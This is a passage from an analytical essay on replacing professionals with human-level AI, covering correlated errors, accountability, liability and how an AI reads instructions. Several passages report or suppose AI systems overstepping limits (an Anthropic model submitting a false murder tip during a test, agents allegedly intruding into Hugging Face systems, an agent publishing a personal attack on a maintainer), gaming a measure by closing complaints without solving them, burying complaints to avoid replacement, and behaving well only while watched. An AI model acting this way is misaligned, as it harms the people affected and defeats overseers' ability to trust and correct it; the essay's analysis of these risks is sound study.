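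These figures matter to the parity argument only if people's errors are less correlated than the models' are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by about 8% at a correlation of 0.77 and by about 32% at 0.2. The comparison is rough, because the human range comes from earlier research and the models included GPT-4o, which is now old. But the gap is wide enough that a better measurement would probably still show one.

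### Many employers, one vendor

Mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same person when many organisations rely on one system, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models this with firms that take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate. Each firm can use its own human ranking or a more accurate algorithmic ranking that other firms use too. If the algorithm's top candidate is gone, a firm using it takes the next name on the same list and repeats the list's mistakes, whereas a human evaluator would have evaluated the remaining candidates afresh. As *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes, sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for every firm taken alone. This is a strong counterexample to premise 2 because the system errs less often than the people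 it replaces.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants through the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and one of the vendor's 555 models then determined whether to recommend them for the position. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If the models' decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of people who applied for four positions would have received no recommendations, but 10% received none. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being turned down everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

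The team also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms that did not share a vendor, and found that rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job, and separate human recruiters would often turn down the same weak ones. Some of the excess at pymetrics may therefore reflect real differences between applicants. It is hard to say how much, because the study did not measure whether the games predict performance at work.

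Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview.

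But the simulation also showed benefits. When firms shared one model and filled one vacancy each, applicants who got offers had more to choose from and ended up at firms they preferred. People who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage. Firms did best with the latest models, which were more alike than randomly selected models but also more accurate.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of exclusion at all. One point in its favor is that firms with vacancies still fill them, so about as many people find work as before. This answers the worry about total unemployment, but it is less reassuring for someone whom the shared system wrongly ranks last, because every firm now ranks that person last.

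### Waymo's driverless cars

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found overall rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

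Waymo's cars do much better on injuries than premise 1 requires, but many of them can make the same mistake at once. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, reports that cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified the cars as being in the way. All 3,067 cars with the new software had the defect, though it caused no collisions. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, but three thousand of them would not all start doing so in the same month.

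The next shared fault appeared on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed in late June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one incident, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

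California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the order covered only California. Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that an update had already dealt with a fault in how the cars respond to officers directing traffic. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the fault involving closed lanes.

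Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and its claim about injuries still holds by a wide margin. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars had about 180. To cancel that advantage, a shared fault would have had to cause about 840 more injury crashes, or roughly one for every five cars in the fleet, before anyone stopped the cars. However, Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its margins of error are calculated as if crashes were independent. The record cannot rule out a rare fault that affects every car at once.

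Shared errors weaken an argument about dependable transport. If the police stop one taxi driver for ignoring a lane closure, the other drivers keep working. When the fault was in Waymo's shared software, passengers in five metropolitan areas lost freeway rides at the same time. They could take another taxi, but a city that ran all its ambulances on one system would need a plan for having to switch it off.

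### When equal error rates are enough

Copies of one system also have an advantage over a group of different people, because a single repair can reach every copy. Waymo's school-bus update reached all 3,067 cars in twelve days, and nobody could retrain that many drivers so fast. But the faulty release had reached the cars the same way, and the repair may not have worked. Claims Journal reports that the regulator is now investigating and that most of the violations came after the repair.

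Testing one copy also provides evidence about all the others, whereas one radiologist's exam result is little evidence about her colleagues. A hospital could run a new version on ten thousand old scans before any patient depended on it. This would catch faults that show up in old scans, but it would be less likely to catch faults caused by a new type of scanner, which is the kind of change that makes every copy err together.

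Human professionals also share errors, since they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that the same people are often rejected everywhere even without algorithms. The standard deviation of 7, which assumes independent errors, is therefore too low for human professionals. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors would more than triple it. A fair test would give the professionals and the copies the same cases and measure how correlated the errors are within each group.

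A clear advantage in accuracy can make up for more correlated errors. Suppose that people err 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, and a system errs 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3. In a thousand decisions, people make 50 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 69, while the system makes 10, with a standard deviation of 55. If the system also erred 5% of the time, its standard deviation would be 120. A thought experiment's conclusion is therefore most likely to depend on the assumption of independent errors when the system is only as accurate as the people it replaces, which is what "human-level" stipulates.

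Even then, the parity argument holds where the harm from mistakes adds up. Fifty mistranslated product descriptions cost a shop about the same whether they appear all on one day or over fifty days. The argument also holds if the professionals already made the same errors, as bank clerks do when they all approve loans using the same credit score. It fails if somebody relies on a second opinion, or if the organisation can handle only a limited number of mistakes at once, regardless of who is liable for them.

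An insurer in that position can still use the system if it deploys it differently. It could install each new version in one branch a week before the rest, so that a faulty update misjudges a few dozen claims instead of a thousand. It could also keep some of its four hundred claims handlers to recheck a random sample of claims every morning, including the morning after a hailstorm.

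## Accountability: who answers for a human-level AI's mistakes

When a claims handler wrongly refuses a claim, the customer can ask who decided and why, the insurer can discipline the handler, and a court can order the insurer to pay. Stipulating that an AI is as skilled as the handler does not settle who would answer for the same mistake.

Accountability means being identifiable, answerable and open to sanction for what one does. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In practice, people also expect whoever made a mistake to learn from it, and victims want compensation.

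| Part | Human professional | AI system | Developer or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being identifiable | Has a name and often a licence | Has no fixed identity unless somebody assigns one | Can register the system, label its output and keep logs |
| Giving reasons | Can explain, though not always accurately | Can produce an explanation, which may not match how it reached the decision | Can explain why it chose, tested and instructed the system |
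| Bearing sanctions | Can lose money, a job, a licence or liberty | Has none of these to lose | Can pay fines and lose customers or permits |
| Learning from them | Usually takes more care afterwards | Changes only through retraining, new instructions or stored notes | Can correct every copy at once |
| Compensating victims | Pays, often through an employer or insurer | Owns nothing | Can pay if it is solvent and the law requires it |

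The last column fills most of the gaps in the column before it, but two remain. Nobody can yet reliably explain why a system made a particular decision, and a company cannot provide the remorse of the individual who made the decision.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the website contained no description of the killer.

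Nobody had asked for the tip, which came from an automated Anthropic test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended action and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

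The police could not have identified the source themselves, because the model left the name and contact fields empty. Their website marked the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Only the company's records linked the tip to its author, and the police learned of the link because the company chose to tell them.

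Anthropic also had to explain why Claude acted as it did. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", and that further analysis might change this view. Anthropic's explanation was an informed guess about the model, whereas a detective could have questioned a human informant directly.

The company did much better at learning from the mistake. It shut down the test process, added a validation step and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was also changing how it trains its models. Such a change could correct the behavior in every copy of a model, whereas catching one human hoaxer doesn't reform the others.

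The case differs most from a human one in the sanctions available. In Pennsylvania, anyone who pretends to give the police information about a crime, knowing that they have none, commits a misdemeanour. The staff who set up the test did not know about the tip, so they lacked the knowledge the offence requires, and no prosecutor could charge the model. The police criticised Anthropic publicly, but none of these reports mentions a fine or a charge. Nobody needed compensation, because of the spam filter. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested someone who lived on that street, that person would have had to seek damages from Anthropic.

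### A professional's role without a professional's penalties

Here is the optimistic argument about roles of this kind.

Premise 1: An AI system does a professional's tasks as well as a competent professional does.

Premise 2: Anyone who does the tasks that well may take the professional's role.

Conclusion: The AI system may take the professional's role.

Premise 2 is false even for people. A surgeon who has lost her licence for falsifying records might be as skilled as ever, but no hospital is allowed to employ her as a surgeon. The argument also ignores that the AI, unlike human professionals, is not subject to the penalties that keep them careful.

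A defender could reply that penalties are only a means to good work, which is already stipulated in premise 1. A system that misses no more tumours than a radiologist who fears for her career doesn't need that fear. This reply is strong if the employer wants good work, but much weaker if the employer would profit from bad work.

Let p be the chance that somebody detects a wrongful act, F the penalty and g the gain. A worker who cares only about money is deterred when

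p × F > g.

Suppose an insurer quietly pays its claims handlers a $200 bonus for each valid claim they refuse. Each wrongful refusal has a 5% chance of being detected, and a handler who is caught loses a job worth $30,000 to her. Her expected penalty is $1,500, far more than the bonus, so she pays the claim. The insurer saves $1,000 on each wrongful refusal. If caught, it must pay the claim plus $4,000 in fines and costs, so its expected penalty is only $250.

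| Who might be deterred | Gain | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | $200 | $30,000 | $1,500 | Deterred |
| AI system | None | None | $0 | The penalty has no effect |
| Insurer, at the current penalty | $1,000 | $5,000 | $250 | Not deterred |
| Insurer, at a higher penalty | $1,000 | $25,000 | $1,250 | Deterred |

While people decide the claims, the insurer's weak incentive does little harm because the handlers have strong reasons of their own not to cooperate. An equally skilled AI told to find any excuse to refuse claims has no such reasons, unless its developer has trained it to reject such instructions. Without that training, the insurer's penalty is the only deterrent left, and it must exceed $20,000 to work. A regulator who set the fine when people decided the claims may have set it far too low and never had reason to notice.

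Copying can help the regulator, however. Wrongful refusals by one system have a common cause, so a single proven case is a good reason to reopen all the others. If each refusal has an independent 5% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one of a hundred does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The insurer will have saved $100,000 and, if the regulator reopens every case, can expect to owe almost $500,000 at the current fine. Reopening them all makes that fine enough to deter the insurer from as few as five wrongful refusals. But this works only if the insurer has to keep records of what the system did and the regulator doesn't accept the first complaint as an isolated mistake.

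### Principal-agent models

Economists have a standard model for getting good work out of somebody with different interests. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as a worker, and pays for results because it cannot observe the agent's effort. Suppose that careful reading raises a claims handler's chance of a correct decision from 80% to 95% and costs her the equivalent of $30 in effort. A bonus b for each correct decision makes care worthwhile to her if

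(0.95 − 0.80) × b > 30,

so the bonus must be more than $200.

If an AI gains nothing from money, the left side is zero whatever the bonus. The right side may be zero too, since careful reading doesn't tire software. In that case the model is no use as a guide. The AI has no reason to shirk and no financial reason to be careful, so its behavior depends on its training and instructions.

But careful reading uses computing time, which the vendor pays for. A vendor paid a flat fee per claim can save money by having the system reason more briefly, and the insurer would find this hard to observe. This is an ordinary principal-agent problem with the vendor as the agent, and a bonus for correct decisions could motivate the vendor much as it motivates a person.

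Researchers disagree about whether these models also apply to the AI itself. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that they count against some fears of catastrophe, because they give no general reason to expect a principal's losses to grow as its agents become more intelligent. For example, people hire lawyers who know far more law than they do. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the literature cannot settle the matter, since most of its models assume that the principal knows what the agent might do and that somebody will enforce the contract. The legal scholar Noam Kolt finds the principal-agent framework useful for identifying problems with AI agents, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

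Carlier and Davidson's point about enforcement seems the most damaging to Hanson's analogy. A client can trust a cleverer lawyer partly because a court can fine her and the bar can expel her. Someone who applies the same reasoning to an AI with a lawyer's skill assumes that these institutions can punish it as they would a person.

### The 1979 IBM slide

A slide that circulates widely online begins, "A computer can never be held accountable," and concludes that computers must therefore never make management decisions. People usually attribute it to IBM. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter user who apparently shared it first, in February 2017, and said it came from a 1979 internal IBM training. The original was among the user's father's work documents until a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding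 a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The attribution to IBM is plausible but relies on one person's account.

The argument needs a premise that is not on the slide.

Premise 1: A computer can never be held accountable.

Premise 2: Whatever makes a management decision must itself be accountable for it.

Conclusion: A computer must never make a management decision.

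Premise 1 is roughly right about sanctions and compensation, but premise 2 is weak. Banks have long let scoring formulas decide who gets a loan, and customers complain to the bank. A more defensible premise is that *somebody* must be accountable for every management decision. This supports only a much milder conclusion, that a computer may make the decision if a person or firm answers for it.

Firms do not always want to answer for their AI systems' mistakes. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's defence and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. A company is responsible for the information on its own website, so the tribunal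 did not need a new theory of AI.

The APA's philosophy blog post *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) opens with the observation that computers now make high-stakes decisions in more and more fields. Whether this is reckless depends largely on how much of the resulting harm firms have to pay for.

### What liability law covers

The European Union's new directive on defective products entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The Commission's proposal already treated software as a product, whether it ran on a device or in the cloud, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* shows. The final text counts AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. It also counts a firm that puts its own name on somebody else's product.

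Under the directive, a victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. Since few victims could explain how an AI system works, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. These rules shift some of the burden of proof to the company, so a victim can win even if the system can't give reliable reasons for what it did.

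However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for their financial losses. It adds that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear any losses its AI agent causes.

Terms that decide who pays for a loss affect how careful a firm has reason to be. Suppose a yearly check costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a $5 million loss that year from 5% to 1%. The check prevents an average of $200,000 of harm a year, so a firm that had to pay the whole loss would buy it. If customers bear the loss, the firm gains nothing from the check except perhaps protection for its reputation.

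The directive would treat the report's running examples differently. A patient whose cancer spread because an AI system missed a tumour could sue the manufacturer. But an error does not prove a defect, and a system that misses no more tumours than a good radiologist may well be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The patient might then receive nothing, as can also happen when a radiologist misses a tumour without being negligent. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer whose claim an insurer's AI wrongly refused would have to rely on the insurance contract. It also wouldn't cover a false tip to the police in Lyon, unless somebody suffered physical or psychological harm.

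Liability for harm during testing is less clear. *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (Latham & Watkins, 2024) says that "manufacturer" includes those who make products solely for their own use, which suggests that a developer is not exempt just because it never sold the system. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, some of them during tests. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were split over reviving the directive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), so courts may have to decide first. ABC News mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI, whose agents allegedly entered the start-up Hugging Face's computer systems without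 authorisation during a cybersecurity test.

### Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

A company can owe damages even if nobody in it did anything wrong. Some philosophers think this leaves open who is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. He held that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict or control its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

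One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use something unpredictable. The owner of a dog with a history of biting doesn't know whom it will bite next, but she knows enough to keep it on a lead. Anthropic could have predicted that a model performing tasks on random webpages would eventually fill in a form, even if it could not have predicted the words of the Philadelphia tip. The list of forbidden actions shows that somebody had considered similar risks. The gap in this case is therefore much narrower than Matthias's argument suggests.

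The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people want to punish a wrongdoer after serious harm, but that a robot isn't a suitable target for punishment and there may be no human who deserves it. Compensation doesn't satisfy that wish, so part of the accountability gap remains. It's less clear how much weight the wish should carry. Courts already don't punish anyone for accidents in which every engineer took reasonable care, and few people conclude from this that society should stop building bridges.

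The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake, that people find somebody to blame too easily. She calls the nearest human a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That person takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

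The case also supports a reply to Elish that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber chose to give one person the dull task of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at tasks like that.

Thought experiments often rely on a human to approve the AI's decisions. Suppose a supervisor at an insurer has to approve 600 decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 48 seconds for each. If a competent handler needs twenty minutes to assess a claim, and the AI is only as good as a handler, she can't check its work properly in that time. Her signature makes her identifiable and open to sanction but adds very little to the quality of the decisions. She could do the job if she instead checked 24 claims chosen at random and had the power to stop the system.

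### Interviews with AI professionals

Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger claim than Matthias, arguing that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible. They analysed fifteen academic papers and then 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom thirteen had technical backgrounds, seven had legal backgrounds and seven studied the social side of AI. They had conducted the interviews for a broader project on accountability, recruiting participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the others reviewed the codes.

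They used this material to list twenty conditions that undermine accountability, such as responsibility spread over many firms, opaque systems and supervisors with no real authority. Two of the conditions came only from the interviews. In twenty passages, practitioners were unaware of accountability standards or had no contact with them. In eight, they said flatly that nobody can punish an AI. "We cannot put an algorithm to jail," one engineering manager said.

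The team turned the conditions into twenty questions and used three public sources to apply them to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. They found seventeen of the twenty conditions. In the main incident, an OpenClaw agent offered code to matplotlib, a popular software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it.

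The incident is good evidence that the first part of accountability can fail completely for a while, but not that accountability was unachievable. The team's stronger claim holds only under the current arrangement, which most reforms would change, for instance by requiring websites to record who operates each agent. Researchers can learn from interviews what practitioners believe and what they have never heard of, but not what is impossible. One interviewee, a computer science professor, in fact described the usual legal solution, in which the victim of a dog bite sues the owner.

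The score of seventeen is also hard to interpret because the team did not apply the questions to an organisation staffed by people. A large hospital with outside contractors, cost targets and frequent staff changes would probably meet several of the conditions too. The score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that AI is less accountable than the people it would replace.

### Legal personhood

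People harmed by an AI can sue its owner only if it has one. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They propose giving such agents a limited form of legal personhood.

Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their model for holding an AI accountable. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign shell companies, so courts allow victims to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the victims. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, so an AI could be subject to sanctions without being able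 to vote. A court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

The main objection to making an AI a legal person is that its owners would use it to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that this could happen, and Air Canada attempted it with its argument about its chatbot. Suppose a firm registers its delivery agent as a legal person with $10,000 in its account, and the agent causes $2 million of harm. If the victims can sue only the agent, they recover half a cent on the dollar, and the firm loses at most $10,000 however badly the agent behaves.

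The comparison with ships also assumes that the seized property is hard to replace. An owner who loses a copy of a program can start another the same afternoon, so seizing software neither punishes the owner nor raises money for the victims, and only the agent's funds are worth taking. A law could require each agent to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it might do, but where the owner is known, it could place the same requirement on the owner without making the agent a legal person.

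The remaining cases are agents with no owner, or none that anyone can find. Personhood would help their victims only if the agents had money. Registration, which Leibo and colleagues also suggest, might help more if it happened when an agent first rented a server. Even an agent that pays its own bills needs a company to rent it one, and that company could ask who will answer for the agent.

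## Literalism and motives: how a human-level AI would read its instructions

No instruction mentions everything its author cares about. A manager who asks a claims handler to clear the complaints backlog by Friday doesn't add that the handler mustn't shred the complaints. Some well-known arguments about AI risk assume that a machine given this instruction would shred them, while many reassuring arguments assume that it would behave like a sensible employee. Both add an assumption about how the AI would behave to the stipulation that it is as capable as a person.

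### The literal genie

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies its goal as stated but violates the intentions of the people who set it. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its developers ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

Premise 1: Developers give a very capable AI the goal of making people happy.

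Premise 2: The AI carries out whichever plan scores highest on the goal as written.

Premise 3: Electrodes score higher than anything the developers had in mind.

Conclusion: The AI implants electrodes, which would horrify its developers.

Premise 2 explains why the AI doesn't settle for a modest improvement in everyone's mood. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, illustrated this in a 2017 talk with a scene from the film *Fantasia* (quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, 2023). Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. When it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.99% sure, which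 would raise its expected score by 0.0009. Flooding the room doesn't lower the score, so the broom adds the bucket.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had told a similar story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, and the device may achieve this by throwing her out. The device also has a Regret Button, and it avoids any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam then kills the user before he can reach the button, which meets that condition. Yudkowsky concludes that with such a device "no wish is safe". The story shows how much a wish leaves out, but the Outcome Pump understands nothing, so it takes a further argument to show that a system with human understanding would fail to fill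 in the rest.

### The charge of inconsistency

Richard Loosemore attacked that further argument in a 2014 paper about an AI nanny that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The nanny has to understand people well enough to outwit everyone who tries to stop it. It must therefore also know that its developers would be appalled, that "happy" was a rough attempt to say what they wanted, and that its own reasoning sometimes goes wrong. Loosemore objects that, in the story, the nanny treats one conclusion as beyond question despite knowing all this. He argues that an AI that reasoned so badly about its instructions would reason badly about everything else and would never become dangerous. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker similarly finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and still cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings, since interpreting what a speaker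 means is part of intelligence.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had given the standard reply a year before Loosemore's paper, in his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argued that the AI may know exactly what its developers meant and still pursue the goal they actually wrote. Bostrom agrees that such an AI would care about their intentions only as far as this served the written goal. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this with contraception. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and this has not turned them against contraceptives.

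The comparison with human evolution shows that understanding an aim doesn't always produce a wish to serve it. One possible case is enough to refute the charge of incoherence. The comparison is weaker support for a forecast of how AI will behave, because developers train language models to do what people mean, whereas nobody selected humans for serving the aim attributed to natural selection.

The reply also assumes a design in which programmers write the goal in code before the system understands anything. As Bensinger put it, there is "no ghost in the machine" to work out what they had in mind. Today a user types an instruction in English, and the same network that interprets the sentence produces the response. Human-level ability doesn't entail the older design, so an author who uses the reply today is assuming that design unless they can show where a modern system contains something similar.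 The best candidate is the score developers use in training. If they reward a model for passing software tests, the tests are a written goal in Bensinger's sense.

Thought experiments about genies also leave out the clarifying questions that competent workers routinely ask. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* points out that an AI built for limited tasks could query its user before and during the work, if it recognised that the instruction was ambiguous. Someone who imagines a human-level AI going straight from "make us happy" to brain surgery should explain why it didn't ask first.

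### Three ways to go against an instruction

Literalism means carrying out the wording of an instruction against its evident intent. Loosemore and Bensinger could talk past each other partly because people use "literal" for three different failures. The table shows each failure in an AI that a manager has asked to clear the complaints backlog by Friday. "Understanding" here means being able to work out what the manager wanted.

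| Failure | Example | What would help | Does human-level ability exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | It takes "clear" to mean "delete" | A clearer instruction | Mostly |
| Chasing the measure | It knows that the manager wants customers helped, but marks complaints as resolved because its score counts closed files | A better measure, or training that doesn't reward the trick | No |
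| Other aims | It knows what the manager wants, but buries complaints about itself so that nobody replaces it | Changing what it aims at | No |

A human-level AI would not misunderstand instructions in ways a competent person would avoid, such as taking a request to make people happy as a request to implant electrodes in their brains. It could still misread instructions in the ordinary ways people do. Loosemore and Pinker are therefore right that such an AI would not make the gross mistakes, but Bostrom and Bensinger were mostly arguing about an AI that pursues the measure it was given for a goal, even if it understands what people meant.

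More ability can make that failure worse. Suppose a system has ten hours to work on the backlog, and can either solve two complaints an hour or persuade six customers an hour to withdraw theirs. If its score counts closed complaints, it will spend all ten hours on persuasion and close sixty complaints without solving any. A system that couldn't persuade anyone would have solved twenty.

People chase the measure too. In 2016 the US bank Wells Fargo admitted that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. They knew that customers hadn't asked for the accounts but opened them largely to meet sales targets.

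Stipulating that an AI *can* handle complaints as well as a person leaves open whether it will. An author can rule out gaming by definition by stipulating instead that it *does* handle them as well, judged by what happens to the customers. This is a much more demanding stipulation, and an argument about a product on sale would need evidence that the product satisfies it.

### Barnett's claim about language models

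Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had given MIRI a reason to expect alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend) to be easier than it had thought. He accepted that nobody at MIRI expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand people. He disputed the claim that it would be hard to produce an explicit function that says how good an outcome is, as people judge it. A system that understands people doesn't automatically provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

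Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. Bensinger doubted that an earlier Yudkowsky would have considered a major part of the problem solved if he had been told that machines would master language years before superintelligence. He asked how, concretely, this mastery would help. One answer was that developers could make a system think in text that people can read. The MIRI side called that a promising direction but far from a solution.

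Another reply compared consulting GPT-4 with dialling a random number and asking whoever picks up what is good, which also takes very little code. Other commenters pointed out that the comparison is unfair because a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision and is far too slow to consult about every step. A language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

Barnett seems right that one step in the older argument has weakened. MIRI wrote in its agenda that it was implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine could use, "even for simple tasks". Developers now largely avoid having to do this. Barnett also quotes someone on the MIRI side admitting that they had not expected such language ability to arrive so early, before AI matched people in science.

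But a judge as good as a person may not be good enough for a system that searches hard for plans the judge will like. Suppose the judge mistakes a terrible plan for an excellent one in one of every 10,000 plans. A system that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a mistake. One that considers 100,000 has a more than 99.99% chance, and it will probably choose the terrible plan because the judge rated it excellent. The commenter VojtaKovarik made a related point. He granted that current models care about our preferences, but said the open question is whether powerful systems would still do so under much greater pressure to optimise.

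Barnett's evidence therefore counts heavily against the fear that an AI would misunderstand its instructions, and somewhat against the idea that nobody can state a decent goal. It is weaker evidence about whether a system has other aims. Good behaviour is some evidence of good aims, and one commenter asked what else people could mean when they insist that models merely predict human preferences without sharing them. But a system with other aims would also have reason to behave well while people were watching.

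### Ambition and its substitutes

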